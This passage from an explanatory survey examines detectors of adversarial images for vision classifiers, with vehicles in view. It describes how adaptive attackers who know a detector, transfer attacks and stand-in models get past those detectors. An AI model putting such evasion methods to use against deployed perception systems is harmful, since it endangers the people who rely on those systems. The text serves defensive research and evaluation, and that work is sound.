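The full method computes a distance at each of several layers and combines the distances with weights fitted on attacked images. Lee and colleagues compared it with a detector based on both Feinman and colleagues' density measure and the classifier's confidence. The table shows the AUCs for one CIFAR-10 network, first with each detector fitted on the attack used in the test and then with each fitted only on the single-step attack.

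| Detector | Fitted on | Single step | Repeated steps | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Density and confidence | Same attack | 0.812 | 0.823 | 0.811 | 0.559 |
| Density and confidence | Single step | 0.835 | 0.162 | 0.768 | 0.563 |
| Mahalanobis | Same attack | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.916 | 0.958 |
| Mahalanobis | Single step | 0.999 | 0.989 | 0.781 | 0.939 |

The Mahalanobis detector transferred well to two of the three new attacks but lost much of its advantage on DeepFool. The density detector's AUC of 0.162 is far worse than guessing, so it usually scored the altered pictures as less suspicious than the unaltered ones. A likely reason is that repeated steps can push a picture deep into the wrong class, where the classifier is very confident. A detector fitted on one attack can therefore give misleading results on another, even when the attacker doesn't know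 about the detector.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) point out in *GraphRectify* that a detector that uses a classifier's internal features needs retraining or adaptation when the classifier is replaced, because the new classifier has different features. Their method for adapting an old detector gave a higher overall AUC than training a new one from scratch, although training from scratch remained competitive when data were very scarce. For a car maker, each update to the perception network could therefore also require a new detector and new tests.

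### Comparing answers before and after simplification

*Feature Squeezing* (2017) observes that images contain much more detail than a classifier needs, which gives an attacker more ways to perturb them. The method removes some of this detail and runs the classifier again. If the classifier's outputs for the original and simplified images differ by more than a threshold, the detector rejects the input.

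One way to simplify an image is to reduce the number of brightness levels. With 8 levels instead of 256, the levels are about 36 steps apart. Raising a value from 100 to 104 then has no effect, because both values round to 109. Raising a value from 90 to 94 has a larger effect than the attacker intended, because 90 rounds to 73 and 94 to 109. But a shift of 4 crosses a rounding point for only about one value in nine, so most of the perturbation disappears. Another way is median smoothing, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood and so removes isolated changes.

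*Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), a follow-up note, reports detecting Carlini/Wagner attacks with 98.80% accuracy on MNIST and 87.50% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy is probably lower on CIFAR-10 because simplifying colour photographs removes detail that the classifier uses, while MNIST's handwritten digits are nearly black and white and lose little.

Feature squeezing resembles the nudge test and probably shares its main weakness of missing images well inside a broad region of wrong labels. The original paper claims only that the method detects static adversarial examples, which are made with fixed attacks.

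### Response profiles of vision-language models

Recent detectors combine several of these signals. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, October 2026) presents a detector for CLIP-type models, which convert images and text into vectors in a shared space. These models classify an image by comparing its vector with the vectors for phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and choosing the closest.

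The detector compares the picture with 70 other phrases, grouped into seven categories: animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants. A perturbation that moves the picture towards "cat" also changes its similarity to many of these phrases, and the attack has no reason to keep the changes consistent. The detector summarises the similarities in 43 numbers, which measure:

- how strongly the picture matches each category
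- whether phrases with related meanings get similar scores
- how far the scores lie from those of unaltered pictures, using the Mahalanobis formula
- how much the scores change after a slight shift, blur or change of contrast.

A small network, trained on attacked and unaltered pictures, turns these numbers into a single score.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested the detector on three image datasets and three models with five attacks, including AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. The attacks that limit the change to each pixel value allowed a change of at most 0.03 or 0.04 (roughly 8/255 or 10/255). The detector's AUC ranged from 0.910 to 0.9995 when they trained and tested it on the same attack, and from 0.901 to 0.998 when they trained it on one iterative attack and tested it on the other four.

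A much simpler detector, which uses only the model's confidence in its label, did slightly better than the response profile on four of the five attacks for one combination of model and image collection. For another combination, the simpler detector's AUC was only 0.583 against the Carlini–Wagner attack. The response profile's main advantage is therefore its greater consistency.

In a separate test, the attacks also took the detector into account. The response profile's average AUC over three attacks was 0.793 on CIFAR-10 and 0.838 on STL-10, a similar dataset with larger images. A Mahalanobis detector attacked in the same way averaged 0.693 and 0.732. The response profile therefore retained some ability to detect adaptive attacks, but much less than its scores on fixed attacks would suggest.

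The detector is also slow. It runs the image model four times for each picture and takes about 29 milliseconds on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor. That is barely fast enough for one camera taking 30 frames a second.

### From AUC to a usable detection rate

Most of these results are AUCs, which are a poor measure of detection at the low false-positive rates a vehicle needs. The AUC averages the detection rate over all false-positive rates, and those below 0.1% make up only a thousandth of that range.

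A detector's AUC is only loosely related to the share of inputs it catches at a fixed false-positive rate. Vashagh and Razavi-Far report that a reduced version of their detector, with an AUC of 0.947, caught 74.1% of adversarial examples at a false-positive rate of 5%. A basic version of the Mahalanobis detector, tested on unfamiliar pictures instead of adversarial ones, had a similar AUC of 0.939 but caught only 54.5% at the same rate. The two measures are also easy to confuse. Lee and colleagues say in their introduction that 95.8% of Carlini–Wagner examples were caught at a false-positive rate of 5%, but their results table gives the same figure as an AUC.

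A simple model gives a rough idea of what happens at lower false-positive rates. Suppose the scores of altered and unaltered images both follow normal distributions with the same spread. Then

detection rate = Φ(√2 · Φ⁻¹(AUC) − Φ⁻¹(1 − false-positive rate)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The table applies this to two versions of the response-profile detector.

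| AUC | Measured detection rate at 5% false positives | Model at 5% | Model at 0.1% | Model at 0.001% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.947 (reduced version) | 74.1% | 74% | 21% | 2% |
| 0.987 (full version) | 92.85% | 93% | 52% | 13% |

The model matches both measured rates closely, though real scores may not follow a normal distribution so far into the tail. The last column uses a false-positive rate of 0.001%, which allows about one false alarm an hour at 30 frames a second. At that rate, the full detector would miss about 87% of adversarial examples, even though the attacker does not know that it exists. The CIFAR-10 test set is too small to check this directly, because the expected number of false alarms on its 10,000 unaltered pictures is only 0.1.

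### Tests on batches of images

A trace that is too faint to identify in one image may become clear over many. This is the idea behind batch tests, which compare a group of incoming images with a reference set known to be unaltered. Grosse and colleagues used the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD = max over functions f of (average of f over the first set − average of f over the second set).

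The functions come from a fixed family of smooth functions. If both sets come from the same source, each function should have nearly the same average on both sets, so the MMD should be small.

On MNIST, the test detected the single-step attack in all 200 repetitions with 50 images. It needed 100 images to detect an attack that changed only about 16 pixels, and it failed to detect an attack on a decision tree even with 500. The test also responds to changes unrelated to an attack. The MMD between two sets of unaltered digits was 0.105. The single-step attack at a budget of 0.07 increased it to 0.281, and mirroring the digits increased it to 0.306.

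Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, published in June, developed a test that needs far fewer images. The MMD is most sensitive to a shift in the average features, while adversarial examples may differ more in how widely their features spread and how they respond to noise. USAD measures both effects and then works out how large a difference could arise by chance:

1. It takes the classifier's last-layer features for the reference set and the batch, and compares how widely they spread.
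2. It adds random noise to each image several times and compares how the features vary in response.
3. It combines the two differences into one statistic, allowing for the correlation between them.
4. It pools the two sets, reshuffles them at random many times, and recomputes the statistic each time.
5. It flags the batch if the original statistic is larger than 95% of the reshuffled ones.

The reshuffling limits false alarms to 5% of unaltered batches if these come from the same distribution as the reference set. Zhou and colleagues tested USAD on CIFAR-10 against a repeated-step attack with a perturbation limit of 4/255. With only 10 images per batch, USAD flagged essentially every altered batch, while an earlier MMD test flagged 29%. An adaptive attack designed to keep the statistic small while fooling the classifier reduced USAD's detection rate to 82% with 10 images but only to 99.8%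 with 20. The detection rate of the measure of spread alone fell from 100% to 19% with 10 images and was only 61% with 50.

These are among the strongest results for any detector, but USAD can only indicate that a batch contains altered images, not which ones. An online service can respond by slowing down a suspicious user's requests or sending them to a person for inspection, as Zhou and colleagues suggest. A car, however, has to decide whether to act on the current frame. If its monitor flags the last 50 frames, the altered one could be a frame that showed a clear road or one that showed a pedestrian. Zhou and colleagues show how to split the statistic into a contribution from each image, so a system can rank the images by how suspicious they are, but the limit on false alarms applies only to the batch as a whole.

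Waiting for a batch also delays detection. At 30 frames a second, collecting 50 frames takes 1.7 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 46 metres. Collecting 10 frames takes a third of a second, or about 9 metres of travel. Even a false-alarm rate of 5% per batch is too high, since separate batches of 50 frames would produce about 108 false alarms an hour.

An attacker can also alter only a few of the frames. USAD flagged 90% of batches in which 20 of the 50 images were altered, 35% of those with 10 altered images, and 4% of those with none. It would therefore probably miss a single altered frame among 50, although one wrong label at a critical moment may cause an accident.

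Finally, the limit on false alarms assumes that the images in a batch are independent draws from the same distribution as the reference set. Consecutive frames from a car's camera are nearly identical and show one street in one kind of weather. An unaltered batch from a foggy road could differ enough from a reference set collected on many roads for the test to flag it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that harmless shifts can trigger USAD. In the one harmless shift they examined, USAD's two measures clearly separated the shifted batches from the adversarial ones, but the test itself checks only whether a batch differs from the reference set.

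## Detector tests against attackers who know the detector

An attacker who knows about a detector searches for an image that is close to the original, that the classifier mislabels, and that the detector accepts. A fixed attack does not require the detector to accept the image, so some of the traces it leaves are by-products of how it searches and are not needed to fool the classifier.

An attacker who knows the detector has to find a small perturbation that produces both the wrong label and an ordinary detector score. How much harder the detector makes the attack depends on how many small perturbations already produce the wrong label. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 adjustable values, and a detector usually reduces the whole picture to one score. If many different perturbations produce the wrong label, some of them may also produce an ordinary score.

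### Ten detectors and three kinds of attacker

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, against attackers with zero, limited and perfect knowledge of the detector. The ten included the detectors of Metzen, Grosse and Feinman and their colleagues. An attacker who can change the input by any amount nearly always succeeds, so Carlini and Wagner recorded the average L2 distance between the successful adversarial examples and the originals. A good detector should increase that distance until a person can see the change.

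Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had reported, even when the attacker was unaware of them. Carlini and Wagner's copy of the detector by Metzen and colleagues caught 99% of adversarial examples from simple attacks. Against their own stronger attack, the best copy they could train detected 81%, with a false-positive rate of 28%. At that rate, a monitor checking a camera's 30 frames a second would raise about eight false alarms a second.

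Another detector ran a linear test on each of several layers of the classifier and rejected an image if it failed any of them. Its designers had reported that the first test alone caught 80% of adversarial examples with no false positives. Against the stronger attack on MNIST, the first test caught 62% with a false-positive rate of 37%, and the whole chain of tests rejected 92% of unaltered digits.

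A third detector measured activity along the directions in which natural images hardly vary, as Tanay and Griffin's account of tilted boundaries would suggest. It worked on MNIST against an unaware attacker. Carlini and Wagner traced its success to the blank borders around the digits, which are almost always exactly black in natural images but which the attack had turned faintly grey in places. CIFAR-10 photographs have no such borders, and the detector found no difference between altered and unaltered ones. On MNIST, an informed attacker could evade it by not changing images along those directions. The method considers only straight-line directions, so its failure doesn't rule out that natural photographs lie on a thin curved sheet.

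The batch test of Grosse and colleagues also failed, although it had needed only 50 images to detect a single-step attack. It missed the Carlini–Wagner attack on MNIST with batches of 100 images, and on CIFAR-10 with all 10,000 test images in one batch. Carlini and Wagner argued that statistical tests would need significant changes to work at all. USAD, which uses a different statistic, has since detected another attack from ten images, so their doubts apply more to the older test than to batch testing in general.

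An attacker with perfect knowledge evaded all ten detectors. The table compares the average distance the attacker needed with and without the detector, for five cases where both figures are available.

| Detector | Images | Detection rate, attacker unaware | Distance without detector | Distance with detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extra class in the classifier | MNIST | 98.5% | 2.05 | 2.26 |
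| Second network, given the image | MNIST | 98% | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Second network, given internal features | CIFAR-10 | 81% | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Variability with units switched off | MNIST | 75% | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Density of internal features | MNIST | – | 2.05 | 3.81 |

The extra class caught nearly every adversarial example from an unaware attacker, but an informed attacker could evade it with changes only 10% larger. The detector by Metzen and colleagues raised the distance an informed attacker had to move an image by 34%, to 0.227. Spread evenly over the image's 3,072 values, that is about one brightness step out of 255 per value, which is too small to see.

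Keeping the detector's parameters secret hardly helped. To simulate limited knowledge, Carlini and Wagner split the MNIST training data in half, trained one protected classifier on each half, and gave the attacker only the first. For the extra-class detector, 98% of the images made for the first classifier also fooled the second, at an average distance of 5.3. Without a detector, the figures were 98% and 5.1.

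### Two detectors that forced larger changes

The last two methods in the table, both from Feinman and colleagues, are the exceptions. On MNIST, each raised the distance an attack needs by at least 80%, enough that people can begin to notice the changes.

The density detector's advantage did not carry over to photographs. On CIFAR-10, the altered picture had a higher density than its original 80% of the time, so the detector scored it as more normal. This seems to conflict with the AUC of 0.922 that Feinman and colleagues reported for the same attack and dataset. However, their detector combined density with variability, and variability alone caught 95% of the adversarial examples in Carlini and Wagner's test on CIFAR-10. Variability may account for most of the earlier result.

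The variability detector was also the hardest of the ten to evade, and the only one that Carlini and Wagner considered not completely broken. It still caught 60% of the adversarial examples in their first adaptive attack. Their search was poorly suited to this detector, and after they reformulated it, the attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the perturbation grew about fivefold, to a distance of 1.1, or roughly five brightness steps per value, but was still invisible. Because the detector switches off random units, the attacker has to find an image that works for many random settings, which is about as hard as fooling a network with unknown parameters.

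If the testers had stopped after the first attempt, the detector's published detection rate against informed attackers would have been 60%. An adaptive test gives only a lower limit on the bypass rate, because a better search may find more bypasses.

### Combining weak detectors

Safety engineers often combine several imperfect safeguards. If three detectors each missed 10% of adversarial examples, and their misses were independent, together they would miss only 0.1%. In 2017, *Adversarial Example Defenses*, by He, Wei and colleagues, tested whether combinations work against an attacker who knows about every part.

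One system combined three detectors that had not been designed to work together: the second network that takes the image as input, the network of Metzen and colleagues, and the density detector. It rejected an image if any of the three did. On CIFAR-10, the average distance needed to fool the classifier and all three detectors was 0.18, compared with 0.11 for the classifier alone, and changes of either size are invisible.

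To find out why the combination added so little, He and colleagues made adversarial examples that evaded one detector and checked whether they also evaded the others.

| Made to evade | Also evaded image network | Also evaded Metzen network | Also evaded density |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image network | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen network | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Density | 21% | 18% | 100% |

The high figures for the density detector partly reflect its general weakness on CIFAR-10. But about half of the images made to evade either network also evaded the other, though the attacker had not tried to make them do so. The detectors therefore miss many of the same images, and an attacker who targets all of them together can search for such images directly. Multiplying the detectors' individual miss rates would badly underestimate the risk of this common-cause failure.

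Combinations designed to work together did no better. One was feature squeezing, which combined colour reduction and smoothing. He et al. took a random sample of 100 pictures from each dataset and found undetected adversarial examples for every one that was correctly classified. On CIFAR-10, the average distance between these examples and the originals was 0.601, compared with 0.214 without any defence and 0.945 against colour reduction alone. These distances are upper limits from an imperfect search, so they don't prove that the combination is weaker than colour reduction alone. The altered pictures also had a lower average suspicion score than the originals, 0.168 compared with 0.225.

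The other planned combination was a group of classifiers, most of which specialised in telling apart classes that attacks often confuse. An attacker had to make all the relevant specialists assign the same wrong label with high confidence. On MNIST, the combination raised the distance an attack needed by only 6%.

The failure of three combinations doesn't prove that every combination will fail. He et al. advise choosing detectors that cover each other's weaknesses, and their results imply that a designer has to show that the detectors do so under an attack on the whole system.

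### Defences that had passed adaptive tests

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate that the share of defences whose designers tested them against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then tried to break thirteen recent defences from three leading machine-learning conferences. Some of these defences were detectors, while others changed the classifier itself.

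The attacks succeeded against all thirteen defenses, most of which added no robustness over a baseline model. Twelve of the thirteen design teams replied, and all twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked. *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (Carlini, 2020) adds that ten of the defenses had passed an adaptive test run by their own designers, while the other three had no such test.

Those tests fell short in several ways. Some designers reused an adaptive attack from an earlier defence without changing it to suit their own. Others gave their attack the wrong goal. For example, an attack might search for the image that most lowers the classifier's confidence in the right label, even though the detector rejects every such image. Even a perfect search would then fail to get past the detector, and the defence would look strong whether or not it was.

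A third problem is that many defences, deliberately or not, made the gradient useless to attackers without removing the adversarial examples. The gradient measures how each small change to the image affects the output, and attackers use it to guide their search. This problem worried Carlini most because researchers had known about it for two years, and the designers had argued at length that it did not apply to their defences.

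The successful attacks were simpler than those the designers had tried, and they used only known techniques. Tramèr and colleagues, for instance, got past many detectors by altering an image so that its internal features closely matched those of a natural image from another class. A detector that uses only those features cannot distinguish the two images.

No single attack worked on all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. A standard set of attacks can reveal a bad detector, but whoever approves a monitor cannot rely on that set alone, because a detector that passes may still fail against an attack outside it. Carlini points out that researchers have little incentive to break their own work, since a broken defence is hard to publish. A company selling a monitor has a similar conflict of interest, so someone else should attack it.

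Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that illustrated different ideas rather than choosing at random, so their result doesn't give a failure rate for defences in general. But they fixed the list before they knew the outcomes, and they reported every case.

Recent tests of Vashagh and Razavi-Far's GraphRectify detector raise similar doubts. Its AUC averaged 0.877 against four attacks that targeted the classifier and detector together. It was 0.836 against the single-step attack and between 0.874 and 0.912 against the three iterative attacks. Iterative attacks should normally evade a detector at least as well as a single-step attack. They did worse here possibly because all the attacks gave equal weight to fooling the classifier and the detector. The iterative attacks may have used their extra steps to make the classifier more certain of the wrong label, which makes an image easier to detect.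 An attacker could try other weightings, so the true AUC against a determined attacker may be lower.

### A verifier trained on adaptive attacks

A detector can also learn from adaptive attacks during its own training. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, a study from November, pair a fixed classifier with a second network, the verifier, which starts as a copy of the classifier. They train it in a loop:

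1. They alter training pictures so that the classifier gives a wrong label and the current verifier struggles to find the right one.
2. They train the verifier to give the original label for these pictures, and to keep agreeing with the classifier on unaltered ones.
3. They attack the updated verifier again, so that the attacks keep up with it.

At run time, the classifier picks a label and the verifier computes its own probability for that label. If the classifier labels an altered picture of a dog "cat" and the verifier gives "cat" a probability of 10%, the suspicion score is 0.9. The system rejects the picture if the score exceeds a threshold. Vashagh and Razavi-Far set this threshold separately for each label so that the system rejects about 5% of unaltered pictures.

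They compared the verifier with four standard detection scores and attacked all five directly. The next table gives the results for CIFAR-10, averaged over three training runs. Energy is a confidence measure computed from the classifier's raw scores for all classes. The Mahalanobis detector is a simplified version of the one described earlier, and the last detector is a small statistical model fitted to the classifier's internal activations.

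| Detector | Budget | AUC | Detection rate at 5% false positives | Bypass rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verifier | 8/255 in L∞ | 0.791 | 38.8% | 57.2% |
| Verifier | 3.0 in L2 | 0.645 | 2.7% | 95.6% |
| Classifier's confidence | 8/255 in L∞ | 0.027 | 0.5% | 99.4% |
| Energy | 8/255 in L∞ | 0.019 | 0.6% | 99.3% |
| Mahalanobis | 8/255 in L∞ | 0.006 | 0.0% | 100% |
| Internal activations | 8/255 in L∞ | 0.030 | 0.0% | 98.0% |

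The verifier's detection and bypass rates for the L∞ budget don't quite add up to 100%, probably because the bypass rate uses the separate thresholds, which rejected 5.55% of unaltered pictures in practice.

The four standard scores did much worse than guessing, although the full Mahalanobis detector had reached AUCs above 0.9 on the same dataset against fixed attacks used in its training.

The verifier did far better than these. It did about as well against two L∞ attacks that were not used in training, with bypass rates of 57.1% and 57.5%. On SVHN and STL-10, the bypass rates for the L∞ attack used in training were 56.9% and 51.3%. The verifier is also fast because each image needs only one pass through each network. But more than half of the successful adversarial examples still bypassed it, and at a false-positive rate of 1%, it detected only 21.5% on CIFAR-10.

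Changing the distance measure to L2 removed most of the protection. With a budget of 3.0, the verifier caught 2.7% of the adversarial examples at a false-positive rate of 5%, so it rejected altered pictures less often than unaltered ones. This budget is well above 1.74, the largest L2 distance that a limit of 8/255 per pixel value allows on a CIFAR-10 picture.

On STL-10, the bypass rate under the same L2 budget was only 37.6%. Image size may explain the difference. STL-10 images have 96 × 96 pixels, so if the networks received them at full size, an L2 distance of 3.0 spread over 27,648 values would be a much smaller change per value than in a smaller image. A measured bypass rate therefore applies only to the distance measure, budget and image size in the test.

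The tests may also understate the bypass rate, because Vashagh and Razavi-Far used targeted attacks, which have to produce one particular wrong label. Tramèr and colleagues note that papers proposing a defence usually let the attacker settle for any wrong label, because a system that resists this easier attack also resists the targeted one. A system that resists targeted attacks may still fail against the easier kind.

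### What makes the verifier work

During training, Vashagh and Razavi-Far also steered the altered pictures towards activation signatures, which are patterns of internal activity typical of the false class. They had expected this component to help by teaching the verifier to recognise well-disguised adversarial examples. They measured what each component contributed by removing one at a time, in what is called an ablation.

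Removing the signatures improved detection. On CIFAR-10, the AUC rose from 0.791 to 0.832 and the bypass rate fell from 57% to 51%, although the verifier became less accurate on unaltered pictures. In a single comparison, removing the training on adaptive attacks reduced the AUC from 0.817 to 0.010 and raised the bypass rate from 54% to 99.8%. Without that training, the verifier did no better than the four standard scores.

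Nearly all of the verifier's resistance therefore comes from training it to label altered pictures correctly. This is adversarial training applied to a second classifier, which fits Tramèr's theorem linking robust detection to robust classification. The verifier seems to catch attacks because it still labels the dog correctly, and it may not have learned any general sign of tampering.

The verifier is also less accurate on unaltered pictures, a drawback familiar from adversarial training. It labelled 85.7% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, compared with 93.4% for the classifier. Pairing the two networks lets the system keep the classifier's more accurate labels, but the system then rejects about one unaltered picture in eighteen.

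### Choosing detectors at random

A bypass rate of 57% applies to an attacker who makes one attempt without testing it first. With three independent attempts, at least one would succeed 92% of the time. An attacker with a copy of the system can test images on it and learn in advance which ones will pass.

Fisher, Shahar and Resheff (2024), in *Neural Fingerprints for Adversarial Attack Detection*, argue that even an excellent detector is inadequate if it never changes and the attacker has a copy. If it catches 99.9% of adversarial examples, the attacker can make 3,000, test them on the copy, and use only the three or so that pass. They propose building a large pool of detectors and picking one or more at random for each input. The attacker can copy the whole pool but can't know which detectors will check a particular image.

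These detectors take little computation to produce. Each "fingerprint" is the average activity of 50 randomly chosen units in the last layers of the classifier. For each class, the method keeps the fingerprints whose values differ most between natural images of that class and images altered so that the classifier assigns them to it. The detector combines several fingerprints to decide whether an input is adversarial. On ImageNet photographs, with two types of network, 20 fingerprints detected between 93.6% and 99.9% of adversarial examples at false-positive rates of 1% to 5%.

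These figures come from fixed attacks with a budget of 0.01 (about 2.5/255) that stopped as soon as the classifier was 70% confident in the false label. The 20 fingerprints were the best of 100,000 candidates, so the results don't show how well random picks from a larger pool would work. Fisher and colleagues describe the test as a feasibility check and did not attack the pool as a whole.

The protection depends on whether the detectors miss different images. Take a pool of 1,000 detectors that each miss 0.1% of adversarial examples:

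- If they all miss the same images, the attacker's three images pass whichever detector the system picks, and the random choice achieves nothing.
- If their misses are independent, the best of the 3,000 images would typically get past about six of the 1,000 detectors, so it would have a 0.6% chance of passing on a single try.

Even the second case is less safe on video. If the same image stays in front of a camera for 30 frames and the system picks a new detector for each frame, the chance that at least one frame passes is about 17%. An attacker can also search for an image that evades as many of the detectors as possible, rather than only choosing among finished images.

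Carlini and Wagner's attack on the variability detector was a search of this kind. It succeeded 98% of the time against random settings, but it needed changes about five times as large on CIFAR-10, and Carlini and Wagner called randomisation the most promising direction for future work. The existing evidence suggests that random choice can make attacks harder, but nobody has measured how much protection the fingerprint pool adds against an attacker who targets it.

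### Watching for a search in progress

Some attackers can't see inside the classifier and have to learn from its outputs. They submit an image, note the label or confidence, adjust the image slightly and submit it again, often tens of thousands of times. A detector that stores earlier inputs can look for such a series without determining whether any one image is adversarial.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, June 2026) describes a detector with two stages. The first stage groups inputs that share many small patches. It checks randomly chosen patches and uses a secret random number in the comparison, which makes it harder for an attacker to disguise similar images as different ones. Once a group contains at least 15 images, the second stage tracks the classifier's confidence in the label it gave the first image. An attacker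 chooses each image based on the classifier's earlier answers, so this confidence tends to drift over the series. Similar but harmless images, such as stills from a fixed security camera, should show no such trend.

In one test on each of two datasets, the method flagged all 100 attack sequences and none of the 300 harmless ones, which included camera stills and noisy copies of a single image. In a separate test that hid attack queries among thousands of harmless ones, it identified an attack after an average of about 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. Two of the attacks need at least 20,000 queries to produce an adversarial example against an undefended model, so a defender would have ample time to block the attacker.

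In that test, Lee, Fang and Chang report a true-positive rate of up to 1.00 and an average false-positive rate of 0.06 on ImageNet. They define the false-positive rate as the share of flagged queries that were harmless, so it isn't directly comparable with the rates reported for other detectors.

Lee, Fang and Chang also tried an adaptive attack that first probes the detector to learn how much random noise will hide the similarity between queries. Against the detector's first stage alone, the attack produced no adversarial example within 50,000 queries for any of 20 images from each dataset. The same attack succeeded on 35% to 55% of the ImageNet images against Blacklight, an older detector that also watches queries. They acknowledge that other attacks might succeed with more queries.

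The method suits an online service, where many images arrive from outside and the operator can suspend an account. In a vehicle, it might raise false alarms, because as a car approaches a stop sign, successive frames look alike and the classifier's confidence in "stop sign" may rise steadily, which resembles the drift the second stage is meant to detect. The harmless sequences in the tests did not include video from a moving car.

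A larger gap comes from assuming that the attacker searches on the live system. Lee, Fang and Chang mention that an attacker could instead build a stand-in and transfer the results, but they don't test this. They note that a good stand-in needs similar training data and can be expensive to build. Someone who buys the car and extracts its software would not need a stand-in. In either case, the attacker sends all 20,000 trial images to the copy, and the detector on the road receives only the final image, with no earlier queries to compare it with.

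## Theorems on detection and classification

Breaking existing detectors doesn't show whether a better one could withstand attack, but a theorem can cover every detector that meets its assumptions, including those nobody has built yet. In the best-known theorem of this kind, Tramèr proved that, if computing time doesn't matter, detecting perturbations up to a given size is as hard as robustly classifying inputs with perturbations up to half that size. This holds even though robust classification looks harder, since a classifier has to label an altered picture of a dog "dog", while a detector only has to reject it.

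### From a detector to a classifier

The theorem treats a classifier and its detector as one system, which either labels an input or rejects it. Write d(x, x′) for the distance between two inputs. The theorem uses three error rates:

- The plain error is the share of unaltered inputs that the system mislabels or rejects.
- The robust error at distance ε is 100% minus the robust accuracy of a classifier that never rejects.
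- The robust error with detection at distance ε is 100% minus the robust accuracy with detection, so rejecting an unaltered input counts as an error but rejecting an altered one does not.

Suppose a system has a plain error of α and a robust error with detection of β at distance ε. Tramèr showed how to build from it a classifier that never rejects, with a plain error of at most α and a robust error of at most β at distance ε/2. The classifier works as follows:

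1. It runs the system on the input. If the system returns a label, the classifier uses that label.
2. If the system rejects the input, the classifier searches all inputs within ε/2 for one that the system accepts, and uses the label of that one.
3. If there is no such input, the classifier picks a label at random.

For example, let the inputs be points on a number line. The unaltered input is at 0, its correct label is "dog", and ε is 8. The system is robust at 0, so it labels 0 "dog" and either rejects every other point from −8 to 8 or labels it "dog". An attacker limited to a distance of ε/2 = 4 moves the input to 4, and the system rejects it. The classifier then searches the points within 4 of the altered input, from 0 to 8. It will find an accepted point because the range includes 0, and that point will be labeled "dog" because the whole range is within 8 of 0. The classifier therefore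 gives the correct label without using the original input.

If the attacker had moved the input to 5, the search would run from 1 to 9 and could fail in two ways. It would miss 0, so the system might reject every point from 1 to 8. It would also include 9, which the system could label "cat". Searching a distance of 5 instead would include 0 but also add the points up to 10. The guarantee therefore holds only up to half the original distance.

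The general proof replaces the number line with the triangle inequality, which states that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Let x be the unaltered input, x′ the altered one and x″ the accepted input that the classifier finds. Then

d(x, x″) ≤ d(x, x′) + d(x′, x″) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

If the system is robust at x, it correctly labels every accepted input within ε of x, including x″. The search also always finds an accepted input in this case, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x′ and the system accepts it. The classifier can therefore fail only on inputs where the system is not robust, which make up a share of β.

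The same argument appears in the theory of error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender repeats every bit three times, so that the only valid messages are 000 and 111. A receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because it takes three flips to turn one valid message into the other. To correct an error, the receiver picks the nearest valid message. That works for one flip, which turns 000 into, say, 010. After two flips, the receiver sees 011 and wrongly picks 111. In general, a code can correct half as many errors as it can detect. In Tramèr's construction, the unaltered image corresponds to the valid message and the altered image to the noisy one.

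Tramèr also proved the converse. A classifier with a robust error of β at distance ε/2 can be turned into a system whose robust error with detection is at most β at distance ε. The system labels the input, searches every point within ε/2 of it, and rejects the input if any of those points gets a different label. On the number line, the classifier is now right from −4 to 4, and the attacker moves the input from 0 to 8. The system searches from 4 to 12, so if the classifier labels 8 "cat", the system finds that 4 is labelled "dog" and rejects the input. The general proof uses the midpoint between the unaltered and altered inputs, which is within ε/2 of both.

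This second construction raises many false alarms, because it also rejects unaltered inputs that lie near a boundary between classes. If a classifier labels 94% of unaltered pictures correctly, but only 75% remain correctly labeled under every small perturbation, the resulting system would accept and correctly label only 75% of unaltered pictures.

### What a slow classifier can prove

Tramèr's classifier requires far too much computation to run in a car. For a CIFAR-10 image and a detector budget of 8/255, it may have to search every image within 4/255, which can be as many as 9³⁰⁷² images. There is no known shortcut for a system built on a neural network.

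Human vision already suggests that robust classifiers exist, but the theorem gives an explicit recipe for one, which is hopelessly slow but needs no training data beyond what the detector used. Tramèr argues that robust classifiers lack data rather than computing power. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can produce a network that withstands attacks on every picture in its training set but fails on many new pictures. Schmidt and colleagues (2018) proved for one artificial task that a more robust classifier needs more data, however much computing power it has. Other artificial tasks do require enormous computing power, but Tramèr considers them unlike natural images. He presumes that human vision withstands small changes to natural images, so some efficient process must be able to do so.

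Tramèr's method for turning a robust detector into a robust classifier needs no extra data, so limits on what classifiers can learn from a given amount of data also apply to detectors. For instance, Tsipras and colleagues proved that on certain tasks any classifier with high accuracy on unaltered inputs must have low robust accuracy. By Tramèr's theorem, any detector on those tasks has the same trade-off for perturbations twice as large.

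The theorem also helps to judge whether a detector's reported results are plausible. Tramèr imagines two defences for CIFAR-10. Defence A is a classifier with a robust accuracy of 90% at 4/255. In 2022, the best such figure without extra training data was about 79%, so most researchers would have doubted the result. Defence B can reject inputs, and its robust accuracy with detection is 90% at 8/255. Anyone who had defence B could build defence A, given enough computing time, so B deserves as much doubt as A, even though it sounds less remarkable because many people expect detection to be easier.

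Few papers report robust accuracy with detection, but a reader can work out a minimum from three more common figures:

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − (false-positive rate + bypass rate + classifier's error rate).

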